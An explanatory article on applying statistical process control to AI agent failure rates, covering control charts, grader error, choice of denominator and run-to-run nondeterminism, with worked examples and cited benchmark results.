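# Statistical process control for AI agent error rates: telling ordinary variation from real change

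## Two kinds of variation and what a control chart does

Statistical process control is a method for deciding whether a change in a measured rate is ordinary variation in an unchanged system or calls for a search for its cause. Walter Shewhart, an American physicist who worked on the manufacture of telephone equipment, began developing it in the 1920s. His main tool was the control chart, which plots a measure over time with a centre line and limits calculated from the process's own past data. People who run AI agents now face much the same problem. They have a daily failure rate but no obvious way to tell which changes in it reflect a real change in the system.

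An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a search engine, a database or a payment system. A run is one attempt at one task, from the instruction to the final result. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its system prompt (standing instructions that come before every task), tool definitions, memory and default settings. A grader, which may be a person, an automatic test or a second language model, then decides whether the run failed.

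Agents and model graders can both give different results when run again. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate agents with a language model as judge, therefore repeats both the agent's trials and the judge's verdicts. It then takes a majority vote of the verdicts and the agent's best performance across its trials. The paper acknowledges that combining the results this way hides how consistent the agent is. A control chart needs the variation between trials, which a best-of-several score discards.

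### Good days and bad days

Take an agent that handles 200 graded tasks a day and in the long run fails on 8% of them, which makes 16 failures on an average day. Suppose that nothing about it changes, and that every task carries the same 8% chance of failure whatever happened to the others. Ten days of results (invented, but typical of such an agent) might read:

14, 19, 16, 11, 17, 22, 15, 13, 18, 15

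The average is exactly 16. Nothing broke between the fourth day and the sixth, but the sixth has twice as many failures, and anyone who saw only those two figures would want to know what went wrong. An agent like this one has 22 or more failures on about one day in twelve.

*On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (Deming, 1975) compares a worker whose process is steady to a blindfolded person drawing handfuls from a mixture of black and white beans. The number of black beans varies from handful to handful, and trying harder does not change the odds.

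Shewhart (1931), in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, used handwriting to show that a controlled quality must still vary, but within a range of its own. A person who tries to write the letter a the same way several times never produces identical letters, yet they remain recognisably different from another person's. Shewhart called a phenomenon controlled when past experience allows people to predict, at least within limits, how it will vary in future. "In control" and "stable" therefore both mean that the range of results is predictable, not that someone is steering the process.

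### Common causes and special causes

The distinction arose from a manufacturing problem. Around 1920, according to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Shewhart, Walter Andrew* (2008), the Western Electric Company, which made equipment for the Bell telephone system, learned that repeatedly adjusting a process to correct its departures from the average could make the output more variable. Yet a large departure sometimes did mean trouble. The company asked Shewhart to find a way to tell the two situations apart, and he responded with a memo dated 16 May 1924. Hunter's *The First Control Chart* reproduces the memo, which offered a form of inspection report to indicate whether changes in the "percent of defective apparatus" were significant. The first chart therefore tracked a proportion, as Quality Digest's *A History of the Chart for Individual Values* notes, and an agent's daily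 share of failed tasks is also a proportion. Shewhart only later joined Bell Telephone Laboratories, which people often credit with the chart, when it opened in 1925.

Shewhart wrote of "chance causes" and "assignable causes" of variation, which Deming called common causes and special causes. Common-cause variation is what a system produces as it ordinarily runs, and no single event explains one high or low result. A special cause is a specific change or event outside the ordinary system that shifts or disturbs the results, and that somebody could in principle identify. In *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality* (1971), Deming equated his special causes with Shewhart's assignable ones, but he objected to calling the rest "chance" because he saw the remaining variation as management's contribution to the trouble and its responsibility to reduce.

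For an agent, common causes of failure might include a vague tool description, a model that handles dates poorly, a steady supply of ambiguous requests, and randomness in how the model generates text. Special causes might include an expired password, a new model version released under the same name, or one customer who uploads a thousand malformed files. The same tool can be a source of both if it times out on one call in fifty, day after day, which is a common cause, and then has an outage on Tuesday afternoon, which is a special cause.

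The two kinds of variation call for different responses. When a special cause is present, the University of Alberta's *Some Basics About Variation* advises investigating immediately to find out what was different about that point, then preventing the cause from recurring if it was bad and keeping it if it was good. An unusually low failure count needs investigating as much as a high one, since it may come from a lucky improvement or from a grader that has stopped catching errors.

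Common-cause variation has no single event behind it, so all the data are relevant, from good days as well as bad, and the remedy is to change the system. Deming describes a small shoe manufacturer whose operators lost much of their time rethreading sewing machines. The owner blamed inexperience and carelessness. But every machine and every operator had the trouble, which suggested a shared cause, and a few tests traced it to cheap thread the owner had bought. The problem ended with a switch to better thread, which no operator could have made. For an agent, the equivalent would be to sort several months of failures by type and then change the model, the harness or the range of tasks the agent accepts.

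Deming estimated from his consulting experience that 85% of trouble comes from the system and 15% from special causes, so he thought a team that only responds to incidents would leave most of its failures unaddressed. He offered the figures only as an indication, and nothing suggests that they apply to software.

### Two mistakes

A person can mistake ordinary variation for a special event, or a special event for ordinary variation.

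In the ten days above, the first mistake would come on day six. An engineer sees 22 failures, looks for an explanation and finds one, because failed runs nearly always contain something odd. The engineer then rewrites the system prompt. The next day has 15 failures, so the rewrite appears to have worked, although 15 is a normal daily count. The rewrite was wasted work at best, and it may also have been tampering, which means adjusting a stable process in response to individual results. Tampering usually increases the variation.

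The second mistake is to dismiss a real change as ordinary variation. Suppose that on day eleven the owner of a database renames a field, and the agent's true failure rate rises from 8% to 12%. The agent fails 24 times that day. Because the team is used to occasional days with 22 failures, it doesn't investigate, and the fault stays in place for weeks.

A team can avoid chasing noise by never investigating, or avoid ignoring real events by investigating every day. Lean Blog's *Two Kinds of Mistakes* (2025), summarizing Deming's later book *Out of the Crisis*, explains that no rule avoids both mistakes. A team can instead choose how often to make each one, based on the harm each does. Shewhart's limits were his attempt at an economic balance between the two. They usually sit three sigma either side of the centre line, where sigma is the standard deviation of the plotted statistic under common-cause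 variation alone.

### The chart and its two phases

Each point on a control chart summarises a batch of runs, called a subgroup. In the running example, a subgroup is one day's 200 tasks. The chart plots the points in time order, with a horizontal centre line at their average and a control limit above and below it. A point beyond either limit is a signal to look for a special cause. For this agent, the centre line is at 16 failures and the limits are about 4.5 and 27.5. All ten days fall within the limits, so none calls for an investigation.

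The Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography calls time order the essential feature of the control chart and a marked departure from the statistical practice of the day, which pooled the measurements and calculated their average and spread. Sorting the ten counts in ascending order, from 11 to 22, would change neither the average nor the spread. But if the daily counts had arrived in that order, the agent would appear to be getting steadily worse.

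A team uses a control chart in two phases. In the first, it computes the centre line and limits from a baseline period of past data and checks whether those days belong to one process. Shewhart describes a case from research on a cheaper electrical insulator. His colleagues averaged 204 resistance measurements in groups of four and plotted the averages in the order the measurements were taken. Several averages fell outside the limits. The researchers found and removed several causes, and a fresh series of measurements stayed inside. After considerably more work, they found no further causes. The second phase makes sense only once a baseline has settled like this. The team then keeps the limits fixed and compares each new point with them as it arrives.

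Shewhart's tables show why control limits have to be calculated from data rather than set by a feeling about what counts as high. For twelve months he followed the fraction defective in two types of telephone apparatus, each with an average near 1%. The worst month was almost the same for both, at 3.0%. The first type's worst month fell outside its limits, as did another at 2.8%, but every month for the second type fell inside. Inspectors had checked about 480 pieces a month of the first type and only about 150 of the second, and the fraction defective varies more by chance in a small sample. Similarly, if one agent handles 200 tasks a day and another handles 40, the same high error rate may indicate a real change in the first but be ordinary variation in the second.

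Shewhart insisted that only evidence from practice, not statistical theory, could show whether acting on such signals was worthwhile. His first large trial covered about thirty typical items that the telephone system used in the millions. In 1923–24 they averaged 1.4% defective. As engineers traced and removed the causes behind points outside the limits, the average fell to 0.8% by 1926. The trial had no comparison group of items without charts, so some of the fall may have had other causes. Shewhart called the evidence one-sided because it showed that points outside the limits had causes that engineers could find, but not that points inside the limits had none. He offered the insulator case as part of his answer to that gap.

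The second mistake is still possible with these limits. After the rise to a 12% failure rate, a day with 24 failures would still fall inside the limits, and the chart would have only about a one-in-five chance of signalling on any given day.

### Stable, acceptable and on target

An agent that steadily fails on 8% of its tasks is in control, but it may still be useless. A control chart doesn't show whether a failure rate is acceptable. If the agent drafts replies for a person to check, 16 bad drafts in 200 could be tolerable, but if it sends payments, 16 wrong payments a day would probably end the service. Deming wrote that a state of control can exist amid "mild but uniform carelessness", and he gave the example of 20 workers on essentially the same operation whose results formed a stable process at 2% defective. They would go on producing 2% until management changed something. Removing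 a special cause only brings a process back to its usual level, so fixing the renamed database field would return the agent to 8%.

An agent can also be unstable even though it does better than the running example every day of the year. If it normally fails on 1% of its tasks but occasionally on 5% for unknown reasons, its owner cannot confidently predict how it will perform next month. Deming considered this a serious commercial defect, because a manufacturer in that position cannot safely promise a customer anything.

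Control limits differ from targets because they are calculated from what the process has done, not from what somebody wants. Suppose the agent's owner has promised a failure rate of no more than 5%, or 10 failures a day, and draws that line on the chart as if it were the upper control limit. All ten days in the series exceed it, so the team would investigate ten ordinary days when it should conclude that the agent, as built, cannot meet the promised rate. A lax target can hide a real change. If the line were at 15%, or 30 failures a day, the team would overlook a day with 29 failures, even though that day is outside the control limits and something has very likely changed.

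All of this assumes that the agent's error rate has a predictable range. Shewhart did not assume this of factory processes. He compared the share of heads in a hundred tosses of a penny thirty years from now with the price of a stock on the same date. Both depend on unknown causes, but only the share of heads is predictable within limits. He reported that in most production processes, some of the unknown causes did not belong to a constant system. Deming went further and held that a manufacturing process is not naturally in control, and that people have to bring it into control by eliminating special causes one at a time.

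There is reason to expect the same difficulty, or a worse one, with agents. The company that runs an agent often does not control the model inside it. The grader can drift too, and Deming held that a measurement process must itself be shown to be in control before anyone relies on its figures. The mix of tasks can also change. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026), a paper on agents that run computer simulations of materials, concluded that results vary little from run to run when the instruction is an explicit single step, but significantly when the task needs complex inference or depends on unstated context. The paper rests on few runs (five for one of its tasks), but if failure rates differ in the same way, a Monday full of hard requests would have a higher error rate than a Friday full of easy ones, with no change to the model or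 the harness. If that happened every week, limits that assume a constant 8% would be too narrow and the chart would raise repeated false alarms. The first thing to find out about any agent is therefore whether its error rate behaves like a stable process, and for how long at a stretch.

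## Deciding what counts as an error and an opportunity for error

The figure of 16 failures in 200 tasks depends on decisions about what makes a run a failure, who judges it, and what to count toward the 200. Different decisions give the same agent different error rates. If a team changes one of these decisions partway through a chart, the result looks like a change in the agent.

### Runs, steps and kinds of defect

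The simplest method is to mark each run as pass or fail and count the failures. A team can also count failed steps, where a step is one action within a run, such as a tool call. Or it can count defects of a particular kind, such as wrong dates or messages to the wrong person. None of these counts can be reliably converted into another, because a run with three failed tool calls may still end well if the agent retries, and a run in which every call succeeds may end with a wrong answer.

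Error rates for agents depend on a written rule for what counts as a failed run. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 258 tasks in which an agent had to read images from a simulated user and then act through simulated phone apps. They scored every run twice. A program gave partial credit by comparing the final data in the apps with the expected data, and a model grader passed the run only if it met five conditions, including accurate information and no unintended side effects. About half of the runs that scored at least 0.8 out of 1 for partial credit failed the model grader's test. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 beat Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus on average partial credit, 0.865 to 0.848, but passed only 41.5% of tasks, against 48.8% for Opus. Near misses may deserve partial credit when an agent drafts text, but a payment sent to a nearly correct account number should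 count as a failure.

The rule also has to cover runs that went wrong for reasons outside the agent. In these tasks, a language model played the user, sometimes badly. When Ma and colleagues dropped the tasks where it did so, GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 41.5% to 45.8%, while that of Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model that had also scored 41.5%, stayed at about 41%. In production, the doubtful cases are runs that a customer abandons, that hit a step limit or that the grader cannot decide. A team can reasonably include or exclude these runs, as long as it treats them the same way every day. If it excludes them, it should also track how many there are, because a fault that makes customers give up could lower the measured failure rate.

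Sorting failures by kind helps find their causes. In 70 of its 132 failures, Opus followed the right sequence of actions but took wrong facts from an image, and in 31 it never completed the main action. In the rest, it missed a requirement or did something unwanted. With the same proportions, the running example would have eight or nine failures a day in the largest category and one or two in the smallest, which is too few for a daily chart to show much. It is therefore better for the main chart to show the overall failure rate, with a tally by kind beside it. Rare but severe errors need a different chart.

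### Failures that raise no error message

The easiest way to count failures is to count error messages in the logs. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested what such a count would miss. He used 24 multi-step tasks and inserted one fault into each faulty run. Some faults produced an explicit error because the tool timed out, disappeared or rejected a renamed parameter. In others, the call succeeded but returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20 to 60%.

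Across 1,920 trials, six models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of trials with a silently wrong value. The second figure overstates how well they detected wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked. Kraishan tried adding an instruction to check every tool result for one pair of models, but it made no measurable difference.

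A team that counted error messages would have missed the trials with silently wrong values, which produced no messages, and charted timeouts as failures even though they did no clear damage. After a timeout, agents reached the same final state as in a separate fault-free run 59.6% of the time, close to the 63.3% rate at which two fault-free runs matched each other.

Checking the final state of the database doesn't solve the problem either, because an agent can give the user a false figure without writing it to the database. This is why silently wrong values left the final state about as consistent as timeouts did. The grader has to read what the agent told the user as well as what it did.

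The study used simulated services, and none of its six models was a leading model of 2026, so the exact rates may not hold for newer agents. It also counted an agent as noticing a problem only if the agent mentioned it. But the gap between the two kinds of fault is large, and the logs miss the same kind of fault whichever model is used. Error messages are still worth charting separately to track how well the tools are working. Kraishan recommends checking values at the point where they enter the agent's context.

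### Who judges the output, and how much of it

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) asked people who build agents how they evaluate them. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and ran a survey that included 86 systems in production or pilot use. Only 31 respondents answered the question about evaluation methods, and they could choose more than one. Among those respondents, 74% used human checking, 52% used a language model as judge and 42% used fixed rules. The sample leans towards the researchers' professional networks, and they present the results as evidence of how teams work rather than as fixed estimates of how common each method is.

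Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark, meaning a curated set of tasks with expected outputs, and relied instead on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Some failures are also discovered late. A team whose agent prepares insurance approvals learned of errors only through consequences such as financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. If a team charts such failures by the day it discovers them, the chart no longer shows when the agent went wrong. The failures belong on the day of the run, and the most recent points stay provisional until the reports have come in.

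Every interviewed team that used a model as judge also used human reviewers. The model scored its confidence in each response, and experts reviewed the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the rest. This uses experts' time well, but the failure rate among reviewed runs can differ from the agent's overall rate because low-confidence cases are overrepresented. Suppose the model marks 40 of the day's 200 runs as doubtful, and experts find 11 failures among them. They also check 32 of the other 160 runs, chosen at random, and find one failure. That makes 12 failures in 72 reviewed runs, or 17%. But each randomly chosen run represents five, so the estimate for the whole day is 11 + 5 = 16 failures in 200 runs, or 8%.

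If the model later marks more runs as doubtful, the 17% will change even if the agent does not. The weighted estimate of 8% avoids this but is noisier than a full count. Its standard deviation in this example is about 5.9 failures a day, compared with 3.8 if experts reviewed every run, so control limits based on a full count would be too narrow for it. A simple random sample of all runs is easier to chart, though it finds fewer failures for the same effort.

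### The grader is part of the measurement

A grader can pass a bad run or fail a good one. If *p* is the agent's true failure rate, *m* the share of real failures that the grader misses and *f* the share of good runs that it wrongly fails, then

measured failure rate = *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

When most runs are good, *f* affects the failure count much more than *m* does. In the running example, 184 of the 200 daily runs are good, so one extra percentage point in *f* adds 1.84 failures to the daily count, while one extra point in *m* removes only 0.16.

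Ma and colleagues measured both kinds of error for four model graders, using the majority verdict of three human experts on 100 runs as the reference. The first two columns below give the error rates, and the last applies them to a day on which 16 of 200 runs really fail.

| Grader | Real failures missed | Good runs failed | Failures reported when 16 are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 3.6% | 27.3% | 66 |
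| Qwen 3.5-397B | 17.9% | 6.8% | 26 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 16.1% | 15.9% | 43 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.6% | 40.9% | 91 |

The tasks were hard, and only 44 of the 100 runs were good, so these error rates probably don't apply to simpler work. The experts' labels were also imperfect, since any two experts agreed on about 89% of runs. Still, a grader that does reasonably well on a benchmark where most runs fail can be almost useless for an agent that usually succeeds. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which the researchers chose as their main grader because it rarely passed a bad run, would report four times the true number of failures here.

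A chart can still show real changes when the grader is biased, provided *m* and *f* stay constant, although the centre line will be at the wrong height and the changes will look somewhat smaller. If the grader itself changes, the chart alone can't distinguish that from a change in the agent. Suppose the agent's true failure rate is 8%, and the grader misses 10% of real failures and wrongly fails 2% of good runs. It will report about 18 failures a day. If an edit to the grader's instructions makes it wrongly fail 6% of good runs, the count will rise to about 25 a day, almost exactly what the old grader would have reported if the agent's true failure rate had risen to 12%.

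Ma and colleagues gave the same saved transcripts to three graders, and GPT-5.4's success rate was 41.5%, 46.4% or 47.2%, depending on the grader. The ranking of the agents hardly changed, so the choice of grader mattered little for comparing models. But to a team following one agent over time, a switch from the grader that gave 41.5% to either of the others would have looked like an improvement of about five or six points.

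An unchanged grader's inconsistency has a smaller but measurable effect. Three full repeats of the benchmark with GPT-5.4 on its high thinking setting gave success rates with a standard deviation of 1.21 percentage points. Repeating only the grading, three times on fixed GPT-5.4 transcripts, gave a standard deviation of 0.95 points. The paper does not give the thinking setting for those transcripts, but they scored between 41.5% and 43.4%, which fits the high setting much better than the medium one, which scored 36.1%.

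Because variances add, the grader would account for about 60% of the variance between full repeats. This estimate is too precise, since three repeats are too few to measure a standard deviation well. If the results are roughly normal, the true standard deviation behind the measured 1.21 could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 7.6 points. For Kimi 2.6, the grader alone varied more (0.79 points) than the full repeats did (0.70), which cannot be true in the long run if each full repeat includes a fresh grading. Still, the results suggest that the grader's noise was not negligible compared with the agent's own variation between runs.

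A team can tell changes in the grader from changes in the agent by having the grader re-mark the same few hundred saved transcripts every week and plotting the scores on a control chart. The transcripts don't change, so any lasting shift in their scores comes from the grader. Before replacing a grader, the team should run the old and new versions on the same transcripts to learn how far the centre line will move.

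### Defects per million opportunities

The denominator can alter an error rate as much as the grader can. The best-known example comes from Six Sigma, a quality programme that began at Motorola in 1986. It measures quality in defects per million opportunities, so that a company can compare a product that has many parts with one that has few:

defects per million opportunities = 1,000,000 × defects ÷ (units × opportunities per unit)

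An opportunity is any feature of the unit that could fail to meet its specification. The programme's target is 3.4 defects per million opportunities.

That number comes from the normal distribution. Suppose a factory makes shafts whose diameters vary normally, and a customer accepts any diameter within six standard deviations of the average. Only two shafts in a billion would fall outside those limits. But *Numerous Sigma Level Tables Need Correction* (Weltman and Swink, 2015) explains that Motorola's managers allowed for the average to drift by as much as 1.5 standard deviations. The nearer limit is then only 4.5 standard deviations from the average, and 3.4 shafts per million fall beyond it.

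The same reasoning converts any defect rate into a "sigma level", which is the number of standard deviations beyond which that share of a normal distribution lies, plus 1.5. This sigma describes the spread of individual items relative to a customer's specification, so a "three-sigma process" is unrelated to the three-sigma limits on a control chart.

The 1.5 sigma shift is contentious. Quality Digest quotes a Six Sigma magazine's definition that treats it as a general theory that any process in control will shift by up to 1.5 sigma over time. According to a comment on Quality Digest, the shift began as a safety margin in design, when engineers simulated a product with every critical component 1.5 sigma off in the worst direction. The commenter says people only later assumed that a process could stay that far off indefinitely without anyone noticing, and calls that assumption absurd.

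According to a defence on iSixSigma, a site for practitioners, the 1.5-sigma shift is a statistical correction for short studies, which understate how much a process will vary over the long term. In this account, the correction applies only to single opportunities and only under certain engineering conditions.

Some allowance makes sense because short studies often understate long-term variation. But the defence does not justify using one number for every process. Weltman and Swink, who accept the convention, warn that the real drift may differ from 1.5 and that the data may not be normally distributed. The critic is also right about detection, because on a chart of averages of four measurements, like the one Shewhart used for his insulators, a lasting shift of 1.5 standard deviations would put about half of all points beyond the control limit.

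The correction is even less justified for an agent. A pass-or-fail verdict has no diameter or specification limits, and the 8% in the running example is already a long-run rate. Adding 1.5 assumes a better short-term performance that nobody has observed.

### Choosing the denominator

Suppose each run in the running example takes 40 steps. If a run is one opportunity, an 8% failure rate is 80,000 defects per million opportunities, which corresponds to a sigma level of 2.91 in a conversion table from the Pyzdek Institute. If the team instead counts every step as an opportunity, and still counts one defect for each failed run, the 200 runs contain 8,000 opportunities. No run has improved, but the same 16 failures now come to 2,000 defects per million opportunities, a sigma level of about 4.4.

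The conversion is just as misleading in the other direction. If each step independently has a 0.2% chance of failing, and one failed step ruins the run, the share of failed runs is

1 − 0.998⁴⁰ ≈ 0.077

An agent with a "4.4 sigma" step therefore fails on about 7.7% of its tasks. The failure rate is lower if failed steps cluster because an agent that misreads a value early keeps acting on it. If every failed run had five failed steps, 2,000 failed steps per million would mean that only 1.6% of runs fail. A customer cannot work out how often the agent will fail from the per-step figure alone.

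Another weakness of using steps as the denominator is that the agent decides how many to take. In the results of Ma and colleagues, the small model Qwen 3.5-4B failed 88.4% of its tasks and averaged 54.5 steps, while GPT-5.4 without thinking failed 70.9% and averaged 27.8. That works out to about 16,200 failures per million steps for Qwen and 25,500 for GPT-5.4, so Qwen looks better despite failing more often, because it took more steps. A fault can also increase the number of steps along with the errors. In Kraishan's trials, a renamed parameter added nearly two steps to the average run.

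For most agents, the error rate should be calculated per run, because a run is what the user asked for. A retry should count as a new run only if the user would see it as one. If every retry counted, an agent that failed once and then succeeded would appear to have a 50% failure rate on a task it completed.

Counting steps is reasonable when the designer fixes them in advance and a grader can judge each one. Fixed steps are common in production, and 16 of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used predefined workflows. The insurance agent always looks up coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, so its owner could chart each stage's failure rate separately and see where a problem began. The number of failed calls per thousand calls to a tool is a sound measure of that tool, but not of the agent.

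Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail, so a week with more of them will have a higher failure rate even if the agent is unchanged. If each step independently has a 0.2% chance of causing failure, a 5-step task fails about 1% of the time and an 80-step task about 15%. Dividing failures by steps brings back the problems above, so it is better to sort tasks by expected length before the agent starts and chart short and long ones separately.

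## How much an unchanged agent varies from run to run

An agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, even if the model, harness and grader are unchanged. Any chart of agent errors has to allow for at least this much variation. Several research groups have measured it by running agents repeatedly on the same tasks.

### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each one, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text.

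A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports a test in which the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" was sent 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, at that setting. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

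The differences begin with rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a much smaller discrepancy can change which one ranks higher.

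The order of addition changes because a server processes requests from many users together and splits up long sums differently depending on how many requests it is handling. One user's answer therefore depends on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab also found that the same multiplication on the same graphics chip gives exactly the same answer every time, which counts against a common earlier explanation that the order changes because the chip's parallel processors may finish in a different sequence each time.

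The company rewrote the relevant routines so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers became identical. The change made the model slower, and a test that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) builds on this work and describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program for serving models. A company that runs its own model can therefore remove this source of noise, but one that rents a model over the internet depends on the provider to do it.

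Tools and environments also add variation. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists tool errors, slow responses, limits on how often an agent may call a service, and the harness's rules for retrying or giving up. For web agents, *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2026) adds pages that load too slowly and servers that fail intermittently. Researchers can hold much of this constant with controls that production systems lack. In *CONTRACTBENCH* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), agents used simulated services that ran on a virtual clock, and every random element of a task had a fixed seed.

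A small difference can change a whole run because each token becomes part of the input for everything that follows. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs in which the model Qwen3-32B, at temperature 0, had to change part of Django, a framework for building websites. The model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. From the 94th, it wrote about searching for the relevant code in one run and about checking the source code in the other. It then searched a single file in the first run and a whole directory in the second. In the first run it put its change in the wrong place and broke the file, but in the second it found the right place and completed the task.

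### Ten repeats of the same 500 tasks

The Django example is one of 60,000 runs that Bjarnason and colleagues collected on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues that uses automated tests to check whether the agent's fix works. They tested three models in two harnesses, each at the developer's suggested temperature and at temperature 0, and ran the full benchmark ten times for each of the twelve configurations. The table gives the mean share of tasks solved and the standard deviation across the ten repeats, in percentage points.

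| Model and harness | Mean, suggested temperature | Standard deviation | Mean, temperature 0 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% | 0.7 | 16.4% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% | 1.4 | 22.3% | 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% | 1.0 | 20.4% | 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 1.5 | 19.2% | 1.5 |
| Devstral 2, nano-agent | 63.5% | 1.1 | 63.8% | 1.6 |
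| Devstral 2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% | 1.5 | 35.4% | 1.7 |

The best and worst of the ten repeats differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. A developer who tested DeepSWE-preview once with nano-agent could have reported anything from 28.8% to 32.4%. A fault in one installation is unlikely to explain the spread, because the researchers ran two of the models on their own machines and used the third through its developer's service.

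Temperature 0 did not make the scores steadier. The paper's abstract reports standard deviations above 1.5 points at that setting, although the full results range from 1.0 to 1.8. Compared with the suggested temperature, the standard deviation was the same in two of the six pairs and higher in the other four. Ten repeats are too few to show that any one of those increases is real, but nothing suggests that temperature 0 reduced the variation. It only made runs diverge later. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, two runs at the same task typically first differed at token 5 at the suggested temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0.

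Setting the temperature to 0 also lowered that model's score by 11 points with one harness and 15 with the other, while Devstral 2 scored about the same either way. A team that does this to get a steadier chart may end up with a worse agent and just as much noise.

Noise limits how small a difference a team can detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that if the standard deviation is 1.5 points, a team needs about nine repeats of each of two agents to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference of 1 point takes 36 repeats of each agent.

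None of the three was a leading model of 2026, and both harnesses kept the whole conversation in the model's context. Many production agents summarise or trim the conversation, which could add variation that the study did not measure. The researchers expect longer tasks to vary more, because an early difference can grow over more steps, but they did not test this.

### Solved at least once, or solved every time

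The mean score doesn't show whether an agent solves the same tasks each time. Two other measures help with this. For a single task, pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^*k* is the probability that all *k* succeed. If an agent has solved a task in *c* of *m* runs, the estimates are

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*m*, *k*)

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*m*, *k*)

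where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* runs out of *a*. The score for a benchmark is the average over its tasks. Take a task that the agent solved in six of ten runs. There are 252 ways to choose five runs out of the ten. Every choice contains at least one success, since only four runs failed, so pass@5 is 100%. Just six choices contain nothing but successes, so pass^5 is 2.4%.

DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts (pass@5), and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). For Devstral 2 with nano-agent, the figures were 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%. The largest gain from retrying was 24.9 points, for Devstral 2 with R2E-Gym at temperature 0. In production, a high pass@5 helps only if a person or an automated check can tell which of the five attempts worked. A customer who gets one attempt gets the average success rate, and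 one who sends the same kind of request every week will notice a low pass^5.

These figures also show that the tasks differ widely in difficulty. If DeepSWE-preview had had the same 34.4% chance of solving every task, it would have solved about 88% of tasks at least once in five runs and only 0.5% in all five. The actual figures were 52.9% and 15.5%, because the agent nearly always solved some tasks and almost never solved others.

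### Why a fixed test set varies less than the binomial formula predicts

If each of *N* tasks has the same probability *p* of failing, the binomial formula gives the variance of the failure count as *Np*(1 − *p*). In the running example, the variance is 200 × 0.08 × 0.92 = 14.7, so the standard deviation is 3.8 failures.

Now imagine that the team also runs a fixed set of 200 test tasks every night. Each task *i* has its own failure probability *p*ᵢ and adds *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) to the variance of the nightly count. If the runs are independent and *p̄* is the average failure probability, then

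variance = Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) = *Np̄*(1 − *p̄*) − Σ(*p*ᵢ − *p̄*)²

The failure count varies from night to night only because of tasks that sometimes pass and sometimes fail. A task that always fails adds one failure every night, which raises the count but not its variance. If runs are independent and the task set is fixed, the variance of the count equals the binomial variance minus a term that grows as the tasks differ more in difficulty. That term is never negative, so the variance cannot exceed what the binomial formula predicts.

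Binomial limits can be much too wide for a fixed set of test tasks. Suppose 9 of the 200 test tasks always fail, 14 fail half the time and 177 always pass. The average is still 16 failures, but the variance is only 14 × 0.25 = 3.5 and the standard deviation 1.9. Three-sigma limits would then be about 10.4 and 21.6, instead of the binomial 4.5 and 27.5. A count of 22, which was ordinary on the sixth day of the live series, would call for an investigation on this test set, but a team using binomial limits for its nightly test would miss it.

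On SWE-bench Verified, all twelve configurations also varied less from run to run than the binomial formula predicts, and on average their variance was about half the binomial value. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, which had a mean score of 31.4% on the 500 tasks, the formula gives a standard deviation of 2.1 points, but the measured one was 1.0. For Devstral 2 at 63.5%, the formula gives 2.2 points and the measured figure was 1.1.

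Mustahsan and colleagues measured the part that comes from differences between tasks. They used the intraclass correlation, a statistic that psychologists and medical researchers use to judge whether repeated measurements agree:

intraclass correlation = variance between tasks ÷ (variance between tasks + variance within tasks)

The variance between tasks comes from differences in difficulty, and the variance within tasks comes from different results on the same task across runs. For pass-or-fail results, the two add up to *p̄*(1 − *p̄*), the binomial variance for one task. The intraclass correlation is the between-task share of this total. If it is 0.7, the run-to-run variance on a fixed test set is 30% of the binomial variance, and the standard deviation is 55% of the binomial one.

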